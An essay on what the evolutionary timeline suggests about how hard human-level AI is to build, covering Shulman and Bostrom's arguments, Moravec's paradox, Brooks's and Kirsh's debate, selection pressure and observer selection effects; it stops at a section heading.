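# What the evolution of intelligence suggests about how hard human-level AI is to build

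## The question and the evolutionary timeline behind it

Biological evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence, so people have looked to it for evidence of how hard human-level AI would be to build. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) defines human-level AI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition sets a minimum because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, software already far outperforms people in many fields, so a machine at exactly the human level in every field is unlikely.

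The evolutionary record is suggestive because no animal was cleverer than an ape for nearly all the time since the first nerve cells appeared, roughly 580 million years ago. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, so whatever turned an apelike animal into one that does physics took about one per cent of that time.

Humans share a neural substrate with many other animals, meaning neurons, their connections and their basic learning rules. Only humans have the full form of the higher cognitive faculties, such as language, abstract reasoning and science. The roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks took the long period of evolution before apes as a sign that perception and movement are harder to build than reasoning. Others suspect that the short period in which humans evolved from earlier apes included a difficult step, or that neither period is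 much help in judging how hard AI is to build.

### The dates and how firm they are

Most of the older dates come from molecular clocks. Researchers count the genetic differences between living species and convert the count into years, using fossils of known age to set the rate. This gives the age of any two lineages' last common ancestor, the most recent species from which both descend.

| Event | Estimate | How far it might be off |
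|---|---|---|
| First cells | at least 4.2 billion years ago | 3.5 to 4.5 billion |
| First nervous systems | 590 to 580 million years ago | 550 to more than 650 million |
| Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses | 574 to 553 million years ago | 545 to more than 600 million |
| Last common ancestor of living vertebrates | 525 to 495 million years ago | fossils set a minimum of about 497 million |
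| Last common ancestor of humans and birds | about 320 million years ago | 300 to 355 million |
| Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 6 to 7 million years ago | 5 to 10 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago | 200,000 or somewhat over 300,000, depending on what counts |
| Writing | about 5,200 years ago | a few centuries |

The date of the first cells is the least certain in the timeline. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) puts the ancestor of all living cells at about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 3.94 to 4.52 billion. Moody and colleagues infer that it already had some 2,600 proteins, about as many as a modern bacterium, so simpler cells should be older still. Rocks give a later date. Space Daily's *A carbon-rich rock from eastern India has been dated* (2026) describes the remains of a microbial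 mat 3.497 billion years old, which its discoverers believe to be the oldest directly dated rock with a confirmed sign of life. Westall (2025) warns in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us* that non-living processes can complicate the reading of such traces. Callier (2026) reports in *A New Study Points to Two Origins of Life on Earth* a proposal that the two great groups of microbes, bacteria and archaea, evolved separately from an ancestor that was not yet alive. If so, the 4.2 billion figure refers to that ancestor, and the first true cells came later.

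The date of the first nervous systems matters more for the argument, and biologists still disagree about it. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) dates the origin of animals to between 613 and 593 million years ago, and the group that includes jellyfish, insects and vertebrates, but not sponges, to between 591 and 578 million years ago. Two Chinese deposits, about 602 and 587 million years old, preserve algae and other small organisms very well but contain no convincing animals of the modern groups. The paper's dates are young because Carlisle and colleagues take this absence as evidence that such animals did not yet exist. They concede that looser assumptions would make every date older.

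In October 2026, *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* challenged that treatment and brought back dates before the Ediacaran period, which began 635 million years ago. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net*, a study of the small freshwater animal *Hydra*, likewise puts the split between the jellyfish group and the ancestors of worms, insects and vertebrates at more than 650 million years ago. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* favors a late Ediacaran date for the first nervous systems, shortly before 539 million years ago. In *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran their analysis on three rival timescales, the youngest of which puts the origin of animals at only 565 million years ago.

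It is also unclear which animal had the first neurons. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, the neurons of jellyfish and of animals with brains almost certainly share one origin, while those of comb jellies (transparent sea animals that swim with rows of tiny hairs) may not. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* leans towards a separate origin, because the cells of the comb jelly's nerve net are fused into one continuous mesh. *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* describes the rival possibility, that neurons date back to the ancestor of all animals and sponges later lost them.

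The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived soon after the first neurons on any of these timescales. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. The date of a common ancestor marks when two lineages split, and neither need have been clever at the time. Shulman and Bostrom put the split between the human and crow lineages at about 300 million years ago. Fossils of early reptiles make it somewhat older, and clawed footprints from Australia, described in 2025, could push it back to about 355 million years ago. These dates don't show when the first animal as clever as a crow lived, because problem-solving leaves no fossils.

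For more recent events, the disputes are mostly about definitions and rates. Estimates of when humans and chimpanzees split depend on assumptions about mutation rates and the length of ape generations. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 300,000 years old, have modern faces but long, low braincases, so a definition of *Homo sapiens* that requires a fully modern skull gives the species a later start date. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia and Egypt a little before 3000 BCE.

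The contrast that started the discussion holds despite the uncertainty in these dates. With the youngest date for neurons and the oldest for the chimpanzee split, the time between them is still more than 50 times as long as the time since the split. With dates of 650 million and 5 million years ago, the ratio is nearly 130. How to interpret the ratio is a separate question.

### Three senses of difficulty

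People who reason from this timeline tend to treat three questions as one: how long evolution took to make a change, how improbable the change was on a planet like Earth, and how hard it would be for an engineer to produce the same result. A change that took evolution a long time can still have been probable, or be easy to engineer.

The time a step took in evolution can be a misleading guide to its difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom note that oxygen-breathing life may have had to wait hundreds of millions of years while microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. The outcome need not have been improbable, though, and engineers can skip this step because they can power machines with electricity.

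A trait can also be unlikely to evolve but fairly easy to engineer, or the reverse. No animal moves on wheels and axles, yet people were building carts more than five thousand years ago. Conversely, a large population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug within days, because mutations arise in billions of cells at once. For most of the twentieth century, no chemist could have designed from first principles the altered protein that makes the bacteria resistant.

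A change can also be very improbable and still have happened quickly in the few places where it happened at all. Observers find themselves only in such places. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

### From evolution's success to the engineer's prospects

The simplest argument from evolution to AI ignores the timeline altogether. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives it two premises:

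1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution could do that, humans can produce AI before long.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless disasters, deliberate prevention or lack of interest stop people from using their abilities. The philosopher Chalmers defines AI as anything at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" as within centuries.

The second premise rests on the fact that evolution has no foresight. If a process with no intelligence of its own could produce human minds, then people, who can plan, ought in principle to be able to do it much faster. Chalmers lists several ways this reasoning could fail. Evolution may have had help from a superior intelligence, relied on processes that are not mechanical, needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To tighten the argument, Chalmers adds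 to both premises that evolution did its work "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and counts extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but anyone who suspects extraordinary luck now rejects the first premise instead, and we can't tell whether they are right just from the fact that humans exist.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries, Chalmers later gave the evolutionary argument only "a secondary role" because of worries about luck and the sheer complexity of evolutionary history. He relied mainly on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He partly answered the worry about complexity by arguing that engineers need not retrace the history of life, only find some process that also ends in an intelligent system.

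Shulman and Bostrom take the argument apart more finely. Their "argument from problem difficulty" runs, in paraphrase:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
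5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before too long.

Here, human-level intelligence is "hard for evolution" if workable designs for it are rare and no smooth path of small improvements leads to them. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this case with a world in which only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces such intelligence. In the non-hard case, a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce something like people. The two cases differ in how much searching through possible algorithms it takes to find one that yields human-level intelligence on hardware that people could actually build.

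Shulman and Bostrom spend most of their paper on premise 2. They give much less support to premise 3, which infers how hard the problem is for engineers from how hard it was for evolution. One could defend premise 3 by pointing to the general cleverness of AI researchers, but, as Shulman and Bostrom say, the evidence for that has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone confident enough in researchers' cleverness would also expect them to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution, and so wouldn't need the evolutionary argument. Premise 3 is therefore useful only to someone who thinks engineers are roughly as good at this search as evolution was, or moderately better.

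Inferences from the timeline need a further assumption beyond premise 3, which is only about the task as a whole. If we conclude that the neural substrate is harder to engineer than language because it took longer to evolve, we assume that the parts rank in the same order of difficulty for engineers as for evolution. That order could be quite different even if engineers found the whole task manageable.

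### Where the difficulty could lie

If some part of the road to human intelligence was exceptionally hard, it could lie in any of four places.

The difficulty could lie before neurons, in the origin of life, the first complex cells, or even the layout of the Solar System. An engineer could skip much of this, for example by running a computer on electricity without reinventing the chemistry by which cells get their energy. But Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's suggestion that the way genomes came to be organised was a discovery relevant to AI, because it made later evolutionary search more productive.

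Another candidate for the decisive invention is the neuron itself, or the rules by which networks of neurons learn. Computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour well, but Shulman and Bostrom allow that the models may leave out something subtle that matters. If the neuron or its learning rules were decisive, an engineer without an equivalent would be stuck however much computing power was available. Some of these features may be very old. Guo and colleagues tracked 299 nervous-system traits and found that they changed fastest around the Ediacaran, though the highest rates fall on short branches of the evolutionary tree, where estimates are least reliable.

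The next stage is animal cognition, the development from simple nerve nets to brains that can recognise objects, control a body, remember places and solve new problems. It includes sensorimotor skills and takes up most of the time since the first neurons.

The last step is the human one, from something like our common ancestor with chimpanzees to people with language and science. This step could be hard because it requires a change in the brain that rarely evolves. The difficulty could also lie outside any single brain, in the conditions that let knowledge start to build up from one generation to the next.

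## Time spent by evolution as a measure of difficulty

The idea that perception and movement are the hard part of intelligence began in robot laboratories, and roboticists later used evolution to explain what they had seen. By 1965, computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers so that the reasoning programs could collect information from the real world. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the result was a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely.

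Robots that moved around did no better. *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984) describes the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, steered remotely by a large computer. The Cart moved a metre at a time, with about 15 minutes of computing before each move. Crossing a large room took about five hours, the full life of its batteries. Meanwhile, chess programs were getting good. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) reports that one from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open in March 1977.

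Moravec gave the best-known statement of this pattern in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Brooks and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky made much the same observation in the 1980s. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, however, thinks the pattern mostly reflects which problems researchers chose to work on.

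*Mind Children* also gives the evolutionary explanation. Natural selection tends to keep improvements, so the longer a skill has existed, the better its design should be. Our ancestors have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. Moravec calls abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not yet very good at it. They don't notice how good they are at seeing and walking because everyone else is just as good.

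In this explanation, "hard" means hard to match. Moravec gives the example of William Shanks, who spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 digits, finishing in 1873, and made a mistake that left every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. These figures compare machines with people, who are very bad at arithmetic and very good at seeing, so they don't measure how hard either problem is in itself. A machine could fall far short of human eyesight and still see well enough to mow a lawn. The explanation therefore matters for human-level AI, which has to match people in virtually every domain, but much less for a machine that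 needs to reason well and doesn't need to see well.

### Brooks's argument from the timeline

Brooks drew a stronger conclusion from the same history. The argument dates from a paper written in 1987 and published in 1991 as *Intelligence without Representation*, and *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) lays out the timeline. On this timeline, single cells arose roughly 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates around 550 million years ago, mammals 250 million years ago, and the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million years ago. Humans appeared in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Because most of evolution's time went into the ability to move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce, Brooks infers that this was much the harder part, and that problem solving, language, expert knowledge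 and reason are "all rather simple" for a creature that already has it.

The dates alone don't give this conclusion. Written out with its missing premises, the argument is something like this:

1. Sensing and moving took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and reasoning and language took only a few million more.
2. The time before an ability appeared went into producing that ability, and not into waiting or unrelated changes.
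3. A million years at one stage contained about as much evolutionary search as a million years at any other.
4. Whatever took natural selection more search will take engineers more work.
5. So sensing and moving are harder to build than reasoning and language.

The second premise is doubtful. Between the first vertebrates and the first apes, our ancestors also acquired lungs, limbs, warm blood and the placenta. Natural selection can act on all of these traits at once, so the years cannot simply be divided among them.

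Brooks and Moravec also measure different things. Brooks counts how long an ability took to appear, while Moravec counts how long natural selection has been refining it since. The two measures can give different results for the same ability. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) dates image-forming eyes in our lineage to about 450 million years ago. If the first nervous systems appeared 580 million years ago, such eyes took about 130 million years to appear and have been refined for 450 million years since. Vision therefore appeared fairly quickly, but its long refinement suggests that human eyesight is very hard to match.

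Counting from the first neuron, language took longer to appear than almost anything else that brains do. Brooks arrives at a short time for language because he starts counting at the apes. That is reasonable for anyone who plans to build on the earlier stages, but it shows at most that language is easy to add to a system that already has an ape's abilities.

### Where to start the clock

Brooks's own dates divide the history of life as follows:

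| Stage | Dates, in millions of years ago | Length in millions of years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cells to first vertebrates | 3,500 to 550 | 2,950 | 84% |
| First vertebrates to the forerunners of the great apes | 550 to 18 | 532 | 15% |
| Forerunners of the great apes to the present | 18 to 0 | 18 | 0.5% |

Taken literally, the method implies that the cell was the hard part to evolve. More than four-fifths of the time passed before the first vertebrates appeared, and for most of that period life was single-celled. Newer dates make the share even larger. If the first cells are 4.2 billion years old and the last common ancestor of living vertebrates is about 510 million, the stage before vertebrates took 88 per cent of the time. An engineer who judged difficulty by elapsed time would start with metabolism and cell division, but nobody thinks human-level AI needs either.

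Where to start the clock depends on which steps an engineer can skip, and the timeline doesn't show that. If we start at the first neuron, because a computer doesn't need cells, the stage from neurons to the forerunners of the great apes takes 97 per cent of 580 million years, and Brooks's conclusion seems to hold again. But someone else could just as well leave out walking, because a program doesn't need to walk.

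John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", noticed the problem a decade before Brooks wrote. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976) responds to a draft Moravec had written at Stanford. McCarthy remarks that evolution apparently spent most of its time at the lower levels, perhaps even on cells without nuclei, before sex existed.

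McCarthy's second objection was to Moravec's argument for neural networks, which was that animals have them. In the 1978 version of the essay, Moravec concludes that their advantages must have been overwhelming, since every modern animal of more than a few cells has one. (Sponges, which have no neurons, are an exception.) McCarthy called this reasoning fallacious, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Natural selection can only modify what already exists, and each modified animal has to live and breed. Neurons may have spread because they are the best way to process information, or because they were the best thing that an early animal's cells could turn into. We would see the same animals today in either case. If the second explanation is right, the time that neurons took to evolve shows how long it took to search a limited set of designs, and an engineer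 may be able to find a design outside that set more quickly.

The two also disagreed about why vision was hard. Moravec blamed slow computers. Moravec estimated that the human visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to a million-pixel image every second. The PDP-10, then the standard research computer, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec lowered this figure to 100,000 because a program would not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

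McCarthy used the estimate to test whether a lack of computer speed was the only obstacle to human-level vision. A computer too slow to analyze images in real time can still analyze a single picture, given enough time. On Moravec's figures, a full analysis of one picture would take about 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and a newer machine could do it in nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were the only obstacle, researchers should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on one picture, very slowly, and nobody had. So researchers also didn't know what to compute. The evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox is compatible with either problem, since long selection could have produced a clever method, a great deal of efficient hardware to run a simple one, or both.

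### Whether concepts were the breakthrough

Brooks rejected another explanation of the timeline, that progress became fast because evolution had come up with symbols, meaning internal representations that an animal can combine and reason with. If symbols were the key invention, AI researchers could skip the slow early stages and start with them. Brooks's reason for rejecting this was that mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than "physically grounded" robots, whose internal signals come straight from sensors and go straight to motors. Brooks thought this was because symbols don't fit a machine's sensors and motors unless somebody has carefully built the connection between them.

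Brooks's evidence was the robots in his laboratory at MIT. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Fifteen separate behaviours drove its arm, and no behaviour in the robot sent messages to another. The arm started searching when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. Another robot, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs without a central record of their positions.

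These machines were good evidence that plenty of useful behaviour needs no reasoning. But none of them went on to reason or talk, so they were much weaker evidence that reasoning is simple once such behaviour is in place. Brooks acknowledged in the same paper that neither approach seemed close to general human-level intelligence.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to *Intelligence without Representation*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) accepts that animals and robots can get surprisingly far by reacting to what they sense, but argues that there is a limit. Reacting works when the surroundings contain enough cues to pick the next move, and when a reasonable move now can't cause a disaster later. It works for a jigsaw puzzle because a player can see or feel whether a piece fits, and one correct piece never gets in the way of another. Making tea for guests takes more than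 reacting, because someone has to count the people, put out enough cups and stack the tray so that it will survive the walk to the parlour. Kirsh's other examples of activities that go beyond reacting include predicting what other people will do, preparing for dangers that are out of sight, taking advice, and much of language.

Kirsh argues that a creature needs concepts for these. Having a concept means being able to recognise a property that several things share, consider that other things might have it, and combine it with other concepts, even when thinking about situations that aren't real. A person with the concept of red can think about red apples and red paint when neither is in the room.

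Kirsh doubts that anyone could get the same result by adding more and more reactive skills. Suppose a robot finds a Coke can by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle. Those cues won't help it find a coffee cup, so the designer has to add another mechanism for cups, and another for the next object. Twenty yes-or-no features can occur in more than a million combinations, far too many to give each one its own reflex. A creature with concepts can instead learn the twenty features and combine them as needed. A designer could in principle work out all the responses in advance, but Kirsh points out that the designer would then be using concepts in place of the robot.

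If Kirsh is right, the speed of later progress is weak evidence of how hard concepts were to get, because they may have been difficult to evolve and then very productive. Kirsh also suggests that the human interval was short because language let people pass on knowledge by teaching, which is much faster than passing it on through genes. Teaching would then account for some of the progress of the last few million years.

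Kirsh is certain that chimpanzees have the capacities in question and that praying mantises don't, so concepts would have appeared during the long animal stage, well before humans. Kirsh's reply therefore doesn't show that the human step was the hard one. It counts against Brooks's description of the animal stage more than against the dates, because those hundreds of millions of years produced whatever a chimpanzee uses to think about things it can't currently see, as well as sensing and moving.

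Brooks's best answer is that even if concepts were a separate invention, they may be useless without a working connection to the world, in which case nobody can start by building them. Kirsh agrees that reliable control systems underlie everyday human activity. The remaining dispute is whether the connection to the world requires a body. *Intelligence without Robots*, another reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposes operating systems and databases as alternative environments. A program in such an environment can, without eyes or legs, look things up, change them and find out what happened. Comparing Brooks's robots with their rivals can't settle the dispute, because both groups of researchers were trying to build machines that move around.

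### What elapsed years leave out

Natural selection needs births, and a million years can contain very different numbers of them. Here are three imaginary lineages with round figures:

| Lineage | Time per generation | Population | Generations in a million years | Births in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1 day | 1 trillion | 365 million | 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Small fish | 1 year | 100 million | 1 million | 10<sup>14</sup> |
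| Ape | 25 years | 100,000 | 40,000 | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> |

Each birth is a chance for a new trait to appear. In the same million years, the fish get 25,000 times as many chances as the apes, and the bacteria get about 90 billion times as many. The gap between bacteria and apes narrows if we count mutations instead of births, but the bacteria still have millions of times as many. A newborn ape carries about 70 new mutations, while only one bacterial cell in several hundred has any.

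Selection pressure also matters. It is how strongly a trait, or more of it, raises the number of surviving offspring. Population geneticists often write this advantage as *s*, so *s* = 0.01 means one per cent more surviving offspring. When *s* is small, a new helpful mutation has only about a 2*s* chance of escaping accidental loss in its early generations. If it escapes, it takes roughly 2 ln(2*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N* animals.

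In the table's population of 100,000 apes, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has a 2 per cent chance of becoming established. It then needs about 2,400 generations, or 60,000 years, to spread to the whole population. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent and the time rises to 600,000 years. So even the same species can improve by very different amounts in two periods of equal length, depending on how much of an advantage the trait gave at the time.

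Evolution can go a long time without progress on a trait because something the trait requires, such as oxygen, is missing. The timeline in Moravec's 1978 essay puts photosynthesis at about 3.2 billion years ago and the first atmosphere with enough oxygen for animals at just under 2 billion. Geologists have since revised such dates, but a gap of 1.3 billion years would be more than a third of Brooks's total, and it would not be evidence of how hard running is.

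Larger brains may also have been slow to evolve because animals had little use for them, even when everything necessary was present. In Moravec's 1980 account, brains reached a moderate size about 450 million years ago, changed little for roughly 350 million years through the amphibian and reptile stages, and then grew sharply in mammals. Moravec's explanation is that amphibians and reptiles moved slowly and mammals moved more. An animal that roams keeps meeting new situations, which Moravec later described as a strong selection pressure towards intelligence, citing clams and sponges as animals that stayed put and never developed any. Octopuses and birds, which are mobile and intelligent, also fit the pattern.

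Evolution's methods also changed over time. Species that adapt faster have an advantage, so Moravec expected evolution to pick up ways of speeding itself up, and he listed sex, death from old age and the ability to learn after birth as examples. He also explained why building in stages is much quicker than designing everything at once. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device has 30 parts and each comes in two versions, trying every combination takes 2<sup>30</sup> trials, or about a billion. If the parts form six independent groups of five, each group needs only 32 trials, or 192 in all. Even if fitting the groups together took another 64, the total would be 256. The result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design, but the search is millions of times faster.

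This is another reason to be careful with short intervals. A late step can be quick because evolution had already built most of the parts, and someone without those parts would need far more than the last 256 trials.

Some of these corrections support Brooks. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees 6.5 million years ago, which is about 260,000 generations. With a population of 100,000, that makes about 26 billion births. A large population of small fish would produce that many in a few centuries. For much of the time since the first neurons, our ancestors were probably smaller, faster-breeding and more numerous than apes. The human stage therefore contained a much smaller share of the search than its one per cent of the time suggests. Strong selection for intelligence would make up some of the difference, as would learning from other people. But unless our ancestors were very lucky,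 getting from apes to humans can't have required a large amount of blind genetic search.

### Age and selection pressure together

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the AI forecasting group Epoch AI, keeps Moravec's explanation but stops relying on age alone. Erdil argues that natural selection has highly optimised a skill only if the skill is old and being better at it was very valuable for survival and reproduction. Selection is slow, and without a large benefit there would have been little pressure to improve the skill. On this view, selection optimises the brain's layout and learning rules, since DNA holds far too little information to specify the strength of each connection.

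Erdil illustrates how slow selection is with laboratory bacteria, in which even a trait as valuable as drug resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common. Three hundred generations take about six days for bacteria that divide every half hour, but about 7,500 years for people.

Seeing and moving pass both tests. The reasoning abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees fail the first because they are too new. Moravec made nearly the same argument in 1991, when he wrote that survival depended on seeing and moving and that competition had organised the brain for them. In Erdil's version, an old skill can still fail the second test.

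The repair also includes a way to recognise optimised skills, which is that people differ little in them. Erdil notes that nobody expects genetic differences to make some people's metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. We tend to call a task hard when the best people are far better at it than the average person, so chess seems harder than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the opposite, and expects AI to take over the tasks with large differences between people first. The comparison only works between people with equal amounts of training, and Erdil treats it as one signal among many.

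That caution is sensible, because the size of a gap depends partly on what we measure, and modest differences in ability can produce a huge difference in output. If one mathematician is a third better than another at each of eight stages of a piece of research, and the advantages multiply, the first will produce about ten times as much (1.33<sup>8</sup> ≈ 9.8). Uniformity also doesn't prove that a design is good. Almost everyone has five fingers on each hand, but this doesn't show that natural selection eliminated four and six because they were worse for us.

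#### Communication

Erdil introduces the second condition to account for communication. Computers exchange data enormously faster than people can talk, even though animals have been signalling to each other for a very long time. Age alone would suggest that machines should struggle to match this ability. Erdil's explanation is that being a good communicator gives an animal little advantage when those around it communicate badly, so selection pressure for better communication would have stayed low until humans began to build up culture quickly.

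This is plausible for open-ended conversation, which requires two participants, but less convincing for animal signals in general. Male frogs and songbirds attract mates by calling, so some kinds of communication have long been valuable.

Comparing speeds is also a strange way to test skill. A copper wire carries more data than air and vocal cords do, but a car is also faster than a cheetah, and that doesn't show that cheetahs were under little selection pressure to run fast. If communicating means working out what somebody is trying to say, computers were far worse at it than people for most of the history of AI. The example does show that a skill's age isn't enough by itself to measure its difficulty. Whether low selection pressure is the reason depends on how one describes the skill.

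There is also a risk of judging how much pressure a skill was under only after seeing how well computers do at it. One independent measure might be the amount of brain that the skill occupies. Nerve tissue uses a lot of energy and, as Moravec points out, an animal is worse off for having any that it doesn't need. A large brain area that has persisted for millions of years has therefore presumably been useful enough to justify the energy it uses. This would be only a rough guide, since a well-designed circuit might also be small.

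#### Designs that stopped improving

The other difficulty is that natural selection may find a good design early that leaves nothing to improve, so a skill that is 500 million years old may be no better optimised than one that is 50 million years old. Erdil raises this possibility, but replies that AI systems' poor performance on some tasks is a reason to think further optimisation does lead to much better designs, while conceding that this evidence isn't decisive. The reply is weaker than it looks, because if we infer from AI's failures that a skill is highly optimised, we can't then use that optimisation to explain the failures.

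Improvement can also stop well short of the best design. In the vertebrate eye, the optic nerve leaves through the retina and creates a blind spot. The octopus has no blind spot because its optic nerve connects at the back of the retina. Vertebrates have kept this fault for roughly 500 million years, even though most of them benefit greatly from good eyesight. Presumably no series of small, individually useful changes leads from one arrangement to the other. This is McCarthy's point about designs that can't evolve, so an engineer may still find easy improvements to an old and valuable skill.

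Natural selection seems to have reached the limit early elsewhere in the same eye. The rod cells that we use in dim light can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. So can the rods of lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours around 500 million years ago, which suggests that our last common ancestor could already do it. Detecting light is thus very old, and it is also very valuable, so it meets Erdil's two conditions. It also shows the expected sign, because healthy people differ little in how well their rods do it. Yet engineers had tubes that could register single photons by the middle of the twentieth century, decades before any computer could reliably recognize a cat in a photograph.

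## Why success on Earth hides how improbable each step was

People can only look back on a history that led to people, so Earth's history is not a fair sample of what evolution does. Inferences from elapsed time wrongly treat it as one. Anyone who asks how hard it was for human-level intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet, whether it evolves on most planets with life or, as in Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

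Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* illustrates this kind of bias with a story from the Second World War. To decide where to put armour on aircraft, investigators counted the bullet holes in planes that had come back. The statistician Abraham Wald advised them to armour the places without holes, because planes hit there had not returned. Our ancestry is a similarly biased sample. About 99.9 per cent of all species have died out, yet every one of our ancestors lived long enough to have offspring, even through at least five mass extinctions. If we treated that record as typical, we would wrongly conclude that lineages rarely end.

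Any step that had to happen before observers could exist could have been extremely improbable, and we would still find that it had happened on Earth. This selection bias doesn't apply to abilities that evolved separately in other lineages, so the intelligence of birds and octopuses is valuable evidence about how hard such abilities are to evolve.

### What our own existence is evidence of

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence about how common beings like us are. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

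Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers called the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone wakes up in a room either way. Then you learn that your number is between 1 and 10. Everyone would find this after heads, but only one person in a hundred would after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101.

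Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it puts 100 times as many people in your position. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms exactly cancels this advantage, so the odds are even.

If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, the self-sampling assumption makes success on Earth worthless as evidence of how probable each step was. All such beings come from planets where evolution succeeded, however rare those planets are. We would need other evidence, such as when each step happened.

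The self-indication assumption, by contrast, makes the hard case extremely unlikely. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us, so the assumption raises the odds of the easy case by that factor. Even biological evidence favouring the hard case by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference. But Shulman and Bostrom note that we evolved late in our planet's life and see no aliens, and that few observers would be in that position if intelligence appeared quickly everywhere. At first sight, then, the assumption favours a world in which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but usually takes billions of years.

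This reasoning is odd because it settles a question about biology using very little biology. It also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we gave that any positive probability at the start. Some philosophers accept such results. For anyone who doesn't, the dates in the fossil record become important evidence.

### Carter's argument

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out the coincidence that intelligent observers had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. The speed of evolution depends on biology and the Sun's lifetime on nuclear physics, so there was no obvious reason for the two timescales to be within a factor of two of each other rather than a factor of a thousand apart.

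Carter compared three possibilities. If evolution typically needs much less time to produce intelligence than a star provides, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it typically needs about the same time, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If it typically needs far longer, most planets run out of time, and the few that succeed most likely do so after much of the available time has passed. Carter chose the third explanation and concluded that intelligent life is rare. His argument assumes that nothing else could have delayed us, which geologists later disputed.

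Carter proposed that the path to intelligence included one or more hard steps, changes whose expected waiting time is longer than the period in which a planet can support life. Whether a step is hard therefore depends partly on how much time is available. Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row with one die, which takes 42 throws on average. This is easy for someone with hundreds of throws, but someone with only a dozen has about a 24 per cent chance.

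### Why hard steps take similar times

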